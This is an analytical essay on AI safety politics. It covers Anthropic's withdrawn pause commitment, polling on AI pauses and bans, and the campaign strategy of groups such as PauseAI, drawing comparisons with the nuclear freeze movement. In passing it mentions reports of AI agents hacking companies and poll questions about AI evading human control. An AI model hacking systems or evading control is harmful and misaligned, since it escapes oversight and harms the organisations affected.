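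It did not mention that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise more than six months earlier. The promise was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 and twice in the spring of 2025. It dropped the commitment to pause in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

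Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have foreseen competition in 2023, and a promise to pause unilaterally is worth little if it lapses when rivals keep going.

The replacement is easier to check but demands less. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, provides for risk reports, outside reviews and a public safety roadmap. Outsiders can see whether a report has appeared, whereas only Anthropic could judge whether its safety measures had fallen behind its models. But publishing a report does not stop a training run. California made a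 similar trade-off when it passed SB 53 in place of SB 1047.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did. But Anthropic's policy page describes its approach as "iterative", and the Seoul commitments allow approaches to "evolve" as long as companies explain the changes publicly. That permission covers all eight numbered paragraphs of the Seoul text, so a company that publishes its reasons can give up even the strongest promise, not to develop a model whose risks it cannot control, and still comply.

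None of the three companies is known to have declared that its condition for a pause had been met. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make weapons of mass destruction, so it applied stricter safeguards. It already had those ready and did not need to stop. OpenAI came closer with its two-week pause over Astra. It announced that pause 16 days before Sanders's office said no company had done anything meaningful.

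### The case for loose wording

Defenders of the 2023 commitments wanted binding rules to follow. The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they were valuable but had to lead to binding rules. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety hoped that they would set the stage for binding commitments.

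There is some evidence that voluntary promises helped bring about binding laws. California and New York passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, much as the Seoul signatories had promised to do. Scott Wiener had cited the companies' existing promises in defence of SB 1047. A company finds it harder to call a safety test impossible after promising to carry it out. But legislators might have acted anyway, and Congress has not passed a comparable law more than three years after the White House commitments.

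Loose wording also makes it easier to get signatures. Companies from the United States, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed at Seoul, and some of them would probably have refused a numerical limit on training or a fixed deadline for every report. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later. Still, the hedges in the Paris Call did not win over Google or Meta, which had both signed at Seoul.

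The other argument is that knowledge of AI changes too fast for precise promises. The 2023 text described safety testing as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and a detailed test from that year would be badly out of date. The promises have adapted. In 2023 companies agreed to report on public releases, while the Paris shutdown promise covers "training and internal use", where OpenAI's models caused trouble in the summer of 2026. But the signatories made that change by writing a new document, and they could update precise promises the same way.

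Wang and colleagues concede that researchers have little evidence on whether voluntary or compulsory rules work better. They would keep voluntary commitments but make each one specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They would also fit the commitments to each company, so that a firm that builds no models would not have to promise to protect any. They suggest that each signatory publish a report on what it has done, for example six months after signing. Companies would then keep some freedom in how they made their models safer, and outsiders would know when to expect a report.

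The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, but did not say when.

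## Which AI demands do voters support, and what do the polls measure?

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they would like legislators to replace AI companies' voluntary promises with binding rules, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question asked.

The best-known polls measure public opinion on the pace of AI. In October 2026, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the figure at 63 per cent in February, with 2 per cent saying "too slowly", and YouGov (2026) put it at 71 per cent in May. In September, Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported a lower figure, half of voters.

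These polls measure a mood, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a six-month pause, a retraining programme or fewer chatbots in schools. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten people in the AP-NORC survey wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, two goals that would need quite different laws. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

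### Polls on particular measures

Polls on specific measures mostly come from organisations that want more regulation. The Future of Life Institute hired the firm Bryson Gillette for its poll and published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, published all its questions in *AI Toplines* (2026). Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a Data for Progress poll on the Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence. The advocacy group Demand Progress released its own poll in *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025).

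| Measure | Pollster or sponsor | Date and sample | What the question proposed | Result (% for–against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Future of Life Institute | Sept–Oct 2025, 2,000 adults | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until proven safe | 64 for |
| No superhuman AI for now, or ever | Future of Life Institute | Same | Not until proven safe and controllable, or never | 64 for |
| Pause plus permanent ban on superintelligence | Data for Progress | Sept 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders-Casar proposal | 68–25 |
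| Temporary ban | AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | More powerful AI "made illegal for the time being" | 63–17 over no regulation; 21–66 against guardrails |
| Control first | AI Policy Institute | Same | No smarter-than-human AI until companies "can demonstrate they can control them" | 82–8 |
| Testing before release | AI Policy Institute | Same | "conduct safety tests before releasing these systems to the public" | 71–13 |
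| Proof of safety before release | Demand Progress | Oct 2025, voters | Companies must prove their systems safe first | 79 for |
| International agreement | AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | "shared safety standards for the most advanced AI systems" | 55–26 |
| Local data-centre ban | AI Policy Institute | Same | No new data centres "in your community" | 57–21 over unregulated centres; 38–47 against regulated ones |
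| General regulation | Future of Life Institute | Sept–Oct 2025, 2,000 adults | "slow, heavily regulated" development | 73–12 |

None of these polls includes a question about a limit on training compute. The closest is in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), where respondents rated their agreement with a global ban on data centres "large enough to train AI systems that are smarter than humans". The researchers averaged the answers with those to two other questions, one about banning sentient robots, so the combined score does not show what people think of the data-centre ban alone. The question also doesn't specify how large a data centre would have to be, which is what treaty drafters disagree about.

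### The same ban at 63 per cent and at 21

The AI Policy Institute polled people on a ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research showed that such systems would be safe. The ban was chosen by 63 per cent when the only alternative was no regulation, but by only 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory "regulatory guardrails". *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) concludes that voters were rejecting unregulated AI more than calling for prohibition.

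That is a reasonable reading, but the second question left out the main argument for a ban. Many campaigners want a halt because they think nobody yet knows how to build guardrails that work. The question described guardrails as "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control", and voters who are offered a working safeguard have little reason to choose a ban.

The institute asked the same 1,007 people both questions, one after the other, so the order may have affected the answers. Showing each version to a random half of the sample would have been a cleaner test.

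Support for a permanent ban is also hard to measure. The 68 per cent who backed the Sanders-Casar proposal were answering a single question that covered both a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's poll let people choose between waiting until superhuman AI was proved safe and never allowing it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30 per cent chose never, so about 34 of the 64 per cent in the table would allow it once it was proved safe. Just before the 2026 midterms, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

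Bryson Gillette's respondents had also read a briefing that few voters will ever see. It said that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, and that it could outmanoeuvre human organisations. The briefing was not one-sided, since it also mentioned "enormous benefits", but it gave respondents more information than the word "superintelligence" does.

Some of the opinions seem weakly held. Among the people who knew least about what AI can already do, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39 per cent supported unrestricted development. Some of them may have agreed with whatever the pollster proposed.

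### Rival polls on SB 1047

In 2024, both sides of the fight over California's SB 1047 polled voters and got opposite results. AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described a bill that required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken "appropriate precautions". It also presented supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' worry that the law would harm small and open-source developers most. Fifty-nine per cent supported the bill and 20 per cent opposed it.

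A California Chamber of Commerce poll found 28 per cent in favour of the bill, 46 per cent against and 26 per cent neutral. In a question quoted by The American Prospect, the chamber told respondents that small start-ups could face fines of "tens of millions of dollars" for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such rules might drive companies and jobs out of California. The chamber said its wording came directly from the bill. The bill did contain large penalties, but very few small start-ups could afford to train a model above its $100 million threshold.

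The AI Policy Institute then wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center sceptical of regulating AI. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten voters supported the bill. This is the most trustworthy of the SB 1047 polls, because a sceptic helped word it, and it suggests that the chamber's result was the outlier. A later poll by the institute alone, *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, found 65 per cent for the bill as written and 25 per cent against.

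These were separate surveys, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Researchers can isolate the effect of a message by showing it to a random part of the sample. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 2,142 Americans, in which some were told that AI was good for the environment and others that it was bad. The positive message lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to help people adopt AI. The messages were about energy and climate, though, and people may be harder to reassure about losing control of AI.

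### Costs, jobs and China

The prospect of even slightly higher energy bills sharply reduces support for data centres. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 per cent supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell by 14 points, to 23 per cent, if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and by only another 11 points, to 12 per cent, if it would add $50.

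Limits on AI would have drawbacks too. In Demand Progress's poll, 79 per cent wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but 57 per cent wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The two questions were about different policies, so the mention of slower progress may explain only part of the 22-point gap.

Pollsters also get different answers when they let people stay neutral. Gallup found in March 2026 that 71 per cent of Americans opposed a local AI data centre. In a survey that ended the same month, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49 per cent opposed and 30 per cent neutral. Navigator Research found 36 per cent in support, 32 per cent opposed and 32 per cent unsure.

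Voters can worry about AI taking jobs without wanting to ban the technology. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against blocking state AI laws. Seventy-six per cent wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. But The Argument, an online magazine that runs its own polls, found that voters opposed a ban on automation for most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

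Polls that mention China have had mixed results. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 voters, in which a majority chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a similar result from a poll paid for by a coalition of artists whose work AI threatens.

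Yet Americans also care about US leadership in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 72 per cent rated its importance at six or more out of ten. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, a plurality said Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. The group advised that this threat could soften support for restrictions. Voters want both safety and US leadership, and campaigners on each side can word a question to emphasise one of them.

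### What a Soviet advantage did to support for the freeze

The nuclear freeze had the same weakness, and it was more pronounced. In 1982 a New York Times/CBS poll found that 72 per cent of Americans supported a freeze on American and Soviet arsenals at present levels. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reports that only 30 per cent would support one that gave the Soviet Union an advantage. The 42-point drop happens to equal the gap between the AI Policy Institute's two results for a temporary ban.

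The Reagan administration argued that the freeze would do that, and much of the debate was therefore about which of the two questions described the real proposal. This was also why Forsberg's decision to make the freeze bilateral mattered so much.

The Change Research result suggests that support for AI rules can hold up better than support for the freeze did when a question mentions a rival. But its question presented a Chinese lead as a possibility, whereas the 1982 question asked people to assume a Soviet advantage. "Stricter rules" are also a much milder demand than a halt. A question about an American pause that China ignored would be closer to the 1982 one, and support for such a pause could fall just as far.

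Other polls from the period show that many people supported a freeze without supporting everything it involved. A Gallup poll cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982) found that over three-quarters of Americans favoured cutting both arsenals by half, which goes much further than a freeze. But when TIME asked about the MX, a missile the freeze would have stopped, only 51 per cent opposed producing it. Cancelling the MX would have been a one-sided step, which probably explains some of the difference. Many people also evidently liked the demand more than the people making it, since TIME found that 54 per cent thought the freeze movement consisted mostly of habitual protesters, while 32 per cent saw it as a genuine grass-roots drive.

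### Do concrete demands poll better?

The AI Policy Institute's survey allows a rough comparison of support for a specific demand and a vague one. In the survey, 86 per cent of respondents agreed that "there should be a guaranteed 'off switch'" for the most powerful systems. 84 per cent agreed that Congress should ensure that "this risk is addressed", meaning the risk of losing control of AI, although that demand specifies no measure. The difference is well within the poll's margin of error of 4.2 points.

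Support seems to depend more on whether the question included an objection. The institute's three statements about control had no counterargument, and 82 to 86 per cent of people agreed with them. When the institute gave arguments for and against a policy, support ranged from 55 to 71 per cent. Pre-release testing for national security risks, which is at least as concrete as an off switch, got 59 per cent support after people had read that it could slow American AI development.

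The off switch is also less concrete than it sounds. *The AI Safety Majority* acknowledges that the question specified no mechanism, and lists several that researchers discuss, from controlling access to chips to cutting a data centre's power. Voters who support an off switch might disagree about which mechanism to use.

Most safety measures poll well. Engagious (2026), a message-testing firm, reported in August that people supported all six policies it had tested, including incident reports, a kill switch and tighter export controls on chips, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The vaguest demand, that AI be regulated, also polls well. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries whether AI "requires regulation" and found substantial support in all of them, regardless of political ideology.

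Specific details do move people when they describe a harm. Toscano and Stone asked when AI companies should face legal liability, and a single death that people could picture drew about as much support for liability as a power plant shutdown. Seventy per cent said companies should be liable for a chatbot that persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 69 per cent for a rogue system that shut down a power plant, and 43 per cent for wrong answers given to a student.

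This evidence gives campaigners no reason to expect a concrete demand to win more support in a poll than a vague one. Support for a concrete demand may still be more useful, because opponents cannot so easily claim to have met the demand.

### How much voters care

In a Fox News poll from May 2026, 40 per cent of voters called it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and another 37 per cent called it very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). People can call any number of problems urgent, so a better measure compares AI with other concerns, as Toscano and Stone did when they asked parents what worried them about their children's future. Thirty-eight per cent named AI's effect on job prospects, well below health (51 per cent), crime (50 per cent) and education (47 per cent), but above climate change (21 per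 cent). Forty-seven per cent of voters were not worried at all about AI when asked about their own jobs over the next two years.

Toscano and Stone also ran a randomised experiment on voting. Each person heard about one imaginary candidate, a Democrat or a Republican, who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Supporters of both parties became more favourable to candidates who backed liability. Republican-leaning voters nationally were fairly neutral about limits on state laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana turned strongly against candidates who supported such limits. Toscano and Stone advise taking people's reports of how they would vote "with a grain of salt". The experiment did not test whether supporting a pause or a ban would win votes.

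The November midterms are weak evidence on this point. Opponents of data centres won nearly every local ballot measure, but those measures covered only data centres, and people could vote no without giving up a preferred party or a tax cut. Voters did face such trade-offs in the races for Congress, but many other issues affected the results. The AP-NORC poll a month earlier had found little confidence in either party's handling of AI, so voters worried about AI had no obvious way to express that worry.

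Polls overstated the freeze's strength at the ballot box. The freeze had 72 per cent support in the New York Times/CBS poll but about 60 per cent in that November's referendums. Only some states voted, and opponents had months to make their case. Mondale's defeat two years later suggests that many people who favoured a freeze chose a president on other issues.

Priorities can change quickly, however. In a discussion of The Argument's polling, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take "a crisis" to make AI matter more to the public.

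## Do simple demands bring out more people, and what do they give up?

People who tell a pollster they favour a pause may still not join a march for one. Many campaigners believe a single clear demand persuades more of them to take part, though such a demand may also be easier for opponents to attack or for politicians to make meaningless.

### The case for one demand

The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford, who studied the nuclear disarmament movement, argued in 1988 that a campaign must describe a danger, offer a remedy, and give people a reason to act themselves. Peace groups' vivid descriptions of nuclear war could leave listeners frightened and convinced that nothing they did would matter. The freeze gave them a remedy they could explain to a neighbour and a petition they could sign.

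A history published by Macmillan calls the freeze "a simple and galvanizing idea" that won support across social classes, in almost every region and even among some Republicans. It says the campaign failed to turn this support into concrete policy and faltered when President Reagan proposed his "Star Wars" missile defences. His proposal may have hurt the freeze partly because it offered frightened voters another simple remedy.

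PauseAI made a similar case for simplicity in 2026, arguing that a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options." It regards the pause as a way to prevent catastrophe and says it would back a better way to do so. A member of the European Parliament had told the group that she agreed with it but needed more public support. PauseAI concluded that experts should supply the arguments while ordinary voters show politicians that they care. The voters' letters need not be eloquent as long as they all ask for the same thing.

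The argument that simple demands bring out more people is plausible, but PauseAI's own history doesn't fit it well. The group has made one clear demand since 2023 and stayed very small for most of that time.

### Disputes inside a movement

In 1993 Benford published a study of how nuclear disarmament groups argued with each other about what the problem was, what to do about it and how to present it to the public. He concluded that such disputes could both weaken and strengthen a movement.

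The freeze drew plenty of objections. FoundSF's *Raising the Stakes*, a radical critique, argued that a freeze would leave each superpower with about 30,000 warheads and free to attack countries that had none. It also complained that the campaign had a plan to pressure American leaders but not Soviet ones. In June 1982 the anarchist paper Fifth Estate ran an article headed "Why we didn't sign your petition", which quoted the left-wing writer Sidney Lens. Lens backed the freeze only because he hoped it would lead to abolishing nuclear weapons. He could support it without giving up on abolition, so the simple demand united people who wanted different things.

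The demand for a pause also unites people with different worries about AI, though with some strain. One PauseAI organiser in Australia estimated that about half of the people who joined cared much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. After a march in London in February 2026, PauseAI reported that people who had come because of present-day harms had settled on the pause by themselves at a meeting afterwards. A participant disputed this and recalled that people at each table had only listed their worries. Members with different worries can share a demand for a while, but a company could win some of them over by protecting jobs or saving water.

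### Is "pause" bad politics?

In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, Clare (2023) argued that AI campaigners should copy British opponents of housebuilding. The most effective of these groups, he wrote, calls itself the Campaign to Protect Rural England, not Pause Housebuilding. Opponents say they only want new homes to be affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife. Few people can object to these conditions, but together they can stop homes from being built. He suggested that AI campaigners ask for independent safety audits, ethics reviews, economic analyses, public risk reports and compensation for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

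Several readers disagreed. One noted that successful campaigns against other technologies, such as genetically modified crops, had opposed the technology openly. Another replied that housebuilders are much weaker than AI companies and face no foreign rival, so AI campaigners have a harder goal and might need a more radical demand. The climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, for example, had called for Britain to reach net-zero emissions by 2025, and the government then adopted a target of 2050. A third reader cited a survey in which 51 per cent supported a pause on AI research and 25 per cent opposed it, while 70 per cent wanted AI regulated the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. On those figures Clare was right that regulation is more popular, but a pause also had majority support.

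His list would also be harder to check. Each of the five requirements needs its own definition, and a company could satisfy all of them with a weak audit and a bland report. Moderate demands can still unite opponents, as happened with California's SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols and audits. But California passed a milder law the following year, while Congress has not passed any kind of pause.

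In 2026, Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". He noted that lawmakers had turned the idea into a moratorium on building data centres, which he expected to crash the AI market. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replied that a pause would buy time to make AI safer, and that people propose one because they think milder policies are inadequate. This answers part of his policy case, but it does not help campaigners whose demand to halt dangerous AI becomes a bill to stop data centre construction.

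A short demand also gives opponents a single target. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, looked to the nuclear freeze for lessons that AI campaigners could use. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, used the same comparison against them, quoting the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

Politicians and companies can also adopt a simple demand in name only. In September 2026 the digital rights group Fight for the Future said that the heads of major AI companies were calling for a "pause". But Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that week that pacing AI did not mean halting training. If campaigners describe such statements as support for a pause, companies can claim to agree with the demand without stopping anything.

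Some people who worry about AI fear that leading companies might form a safety consortium, win seats on the body that decides which research may continue, and then block their competitors while exempting their own work as "safety research". PauseAI responds by keeping its demand so clear that supporters would notice any tampering. They would notice it more easily with a numerical limit than with the word "pause", which could mean anything from a treaty to a two-week delay.

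An actual pause on AI could look like a win for the people who marched for it and still turn out badly. *We're Not Ready* imagines a pause that rests on executive orders, which the next president would probably cancel. In that scenario, enforcement is patchy, and chips and algorithms keep improving. The essay tentatively calls this outcome "a bad thing".

### Protests against other technologies

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked for cases in which protesters had helped restrain a technology. Harrison spent two to four hours on each case and estimated how many percentage points the protests had added to the chance of the result, such as 30 to 50. The table shows some of the cases.

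| Result | What protesters wanted | Estimated effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Britain set tougher climate targets, 2019 | Net-zero emissions by 2025 | 40–70 |
| Harvard researchers shelved a test flight for a sun-dimming experiment, 2021 | Cancel the project | 30–60 |
| Europe stopped approving new GM crops, 1999 | No GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan became more willing to negotiate, 1980s | A mutual nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
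| The US and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties, 1987 and 1991 | A mutual nuclear freeze | 5–15 |
| Germany phased out nuclear power, 2011–2023 | No nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Governments first banned CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | No CFCs | 5–25 |

All of these demands fit into a few words, but that is little evidence of whether simplicity helped. Harrison chose cases in which protests might have mattered, so the collection leaves out simple demands that failed, and it has no complicated demands for comparison. The numbers are one person's judgement after brief research, and Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, warns that the case studies may miss important facts.

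The GM estimate rests on more work, including 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians. Activists had questioned the technology since the 1980s, but most Europeans paid little attention. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. In those years, mad cow disease made people afraid of food, the first GM crops arrived in Europe, and scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. The disease and the cloning were unrelated to GM crops, but both made newspapers and their readers more suspicious of the crops.

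The protesters also had allies in several governments and a coalition of farmers, consumer groups and religious organisations. They could win concessions from one company at a time. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other chains followed within about a year. A clear demand probably helped, because a supermarket manager knew exactly what to take off the shelves. But campaigners had been criticising GM crops for a decade before news coverage turned in their favour.

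Experiments can separate the effect of a demand from the effect of events. In two experiments published in 2022 by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, about 2,800 people read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the same movement. Support for the moderate group rose when the radical group used extreme tactics, but not when it had an extreme agenda. This counts against the hope that demanding a total halt will, by itself, make milder AI rules look reasonable.

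Those experiments measured opinions, not turnout. A campaign could measure turnout by inviting half of its mailing list to march for one demand and the other half to march for several, then counting how many came from each half.

### Who turned up for AI

AI protests in 2026 offer rougher evidence. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters in September, and KQED reported the same number outside OpenAI's office a month later. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported about 1,000 people at a November march in London for an AI pause. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported "hundreds" at a December march there with broader demands.

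| Date in 2026 | Place | Main demand | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | Pause AI | About 300 |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI race | About two dozen |
| 20 October | San Francisco, one of 50 cities and campuses | Freeze AI now | About two dozen |
| 21 November | London | Pause the most advanced AI | About 1,000 |
| 5 December | London | Democratic oversight and regulation of AI | Hundreds |

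The demands in the first four rows are about equally simple, yet the largest crowd was roughly 40 times the smallest, so something other than simplicity must explain most of that difference. The San Francisco figure for 20 October also understates that day's turnout, because activists met in many other places. Nobody seems to have published a national total.

Protests with a short slogan still carried more than one message. According to KQED, signs outside OpenAI read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The New York rally of June 1982 also combined demands under the theme "Freeze the Arms Race -- Fund Human Needs", according to Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012).

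The last two London marches come closest to a fair comparison. Both took place on a Saturday, started near the BBC's headquarters and headed for Downing Street. PauseAI organised the November march, and Extinction Rebellion and a newer group, Pull The Plug, organised the one in December. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright, discrimination and damage to the environment, and let people choose a climate, trade union or student bloc. PauseAI's march had the narrower demand and drew more people. This is weak evidence that simple demands bring out more people, because "hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, the organisers had different supporters, and some people may have felt that one march was enough.

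The growth of PauseAI's British branch suggests that the news, rather than a simple demand, brought people in. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that only two people came to the branch's first protest, outside Google DeepMind in 2023. The branch kept asking for the same thing for three years. In September 2026, tens of thousands signed up within days, after reports of AI agents hacking companies and a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. "Suddenly the message clicks," said Joseph Miller, the branch's director. It did help that a campaign already existed for frightened people to join.

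Few of the new supporters marched. If 20,000 people signed up in September, the November crowd was one-twentieth that size. The sociologist Doug McAdam found a similar gap when he studied Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to know other participants and to have worked in activist groups.

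Building such ties takes time and money. PauseAI says it had spent less than $600,000 across more than 15 countries by mid-2026. It had also published a statement much like the Future of Life Institute's on superintelligence, but attracted far fewer signatures than the better-known institute. Irreplaceable, which organised the October walkout, had 22 partner groups, including National Nurses United and the Women's March, but had launched only in August.

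The nuclear freeze campaign had more time to organise before its New York rally. Wittner records that three established peace organisations and Forsberg's own institute jointly published her "Call" in April 1980, and the rally came 26 months later. The equivalent date for Irreplaceable would be October 2028, just before a presidential election. The freeze's supporters had also grown up with air-raid drills and photographs of Hiroshima, while the worst harm that AI campaigners warn about has not happened.

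### A slogan for the public and a text for legislators

Campaigns can try to get the benefits of both approaches by giving the public a slogan and legislators a detailed text. Marchers don't need details such as the definition of training compute that a law limiting it would require. PauseAI, for example, builds public support and leaves most of the drafting to policy groups.

The nuclear freeze shows that a simple slogan can help a movement influence decisions the slogan doesn't cover. In December 1982 Congress refused to pay for the first five MX missiles until the government had an acceptable plan for basing them. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the movement and write that no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation. Congress could withhold money for one missile even though it could not enact a bilateral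 freeze by itself.

A campaign's slogan and its policy text start to diverge when the slogan catches on before anyone has agreed on the text. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* schedules recruitment for 2026 and gives the coalition 2027 to develop "a shared federal agenda on AI". Politicians would endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown" in 2028, and binding rules would be in place by 1 January 2030. If "Freeze AI Now" catches on before the agenda is ready, politicians will write their own version, as Congress did when it rewrote the nuclear freeze to put reductions first.

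A campaign's slogan and its detailed text can also ask for different things. The 2030 goal in Irreplaceable's plan includes a legal barrier against AI that endangers people and the planet, which would let other AI development continue. A marcher who wanted all AI development to stop might see that as a betrayal. In other cases the text is stricter than the slogan. MIRI's draft treaty would have inspectors check what scientists are researching, and probably few people who sign a petition for a pause expect that.

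A coalition built on a simple demand can also find it hard to bargain, because a politician who offers a compromise needs to know who can accept it. The American civil rights movement had recognised leaders whom politicians could call. A coalition that agrees only on a slogan may have nobody with the authority to accept a 12-month pause instead of an indefinite one, or a higher compute threshold in return for stronger inspections.

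Forsberg's four-page "Call" reduced these risks because supporters could compare any bill in Congress with what they had asked for. An AI campaign could do the same by stating on one page which training runs must stop, who would check, what work could continue and what would end the halt. The nurses, climate activists and AI safety groups behind the October walkout would then have to settle their differences before winning anything, and some might leave. Irreplaceable has put that discussion off until 2027.
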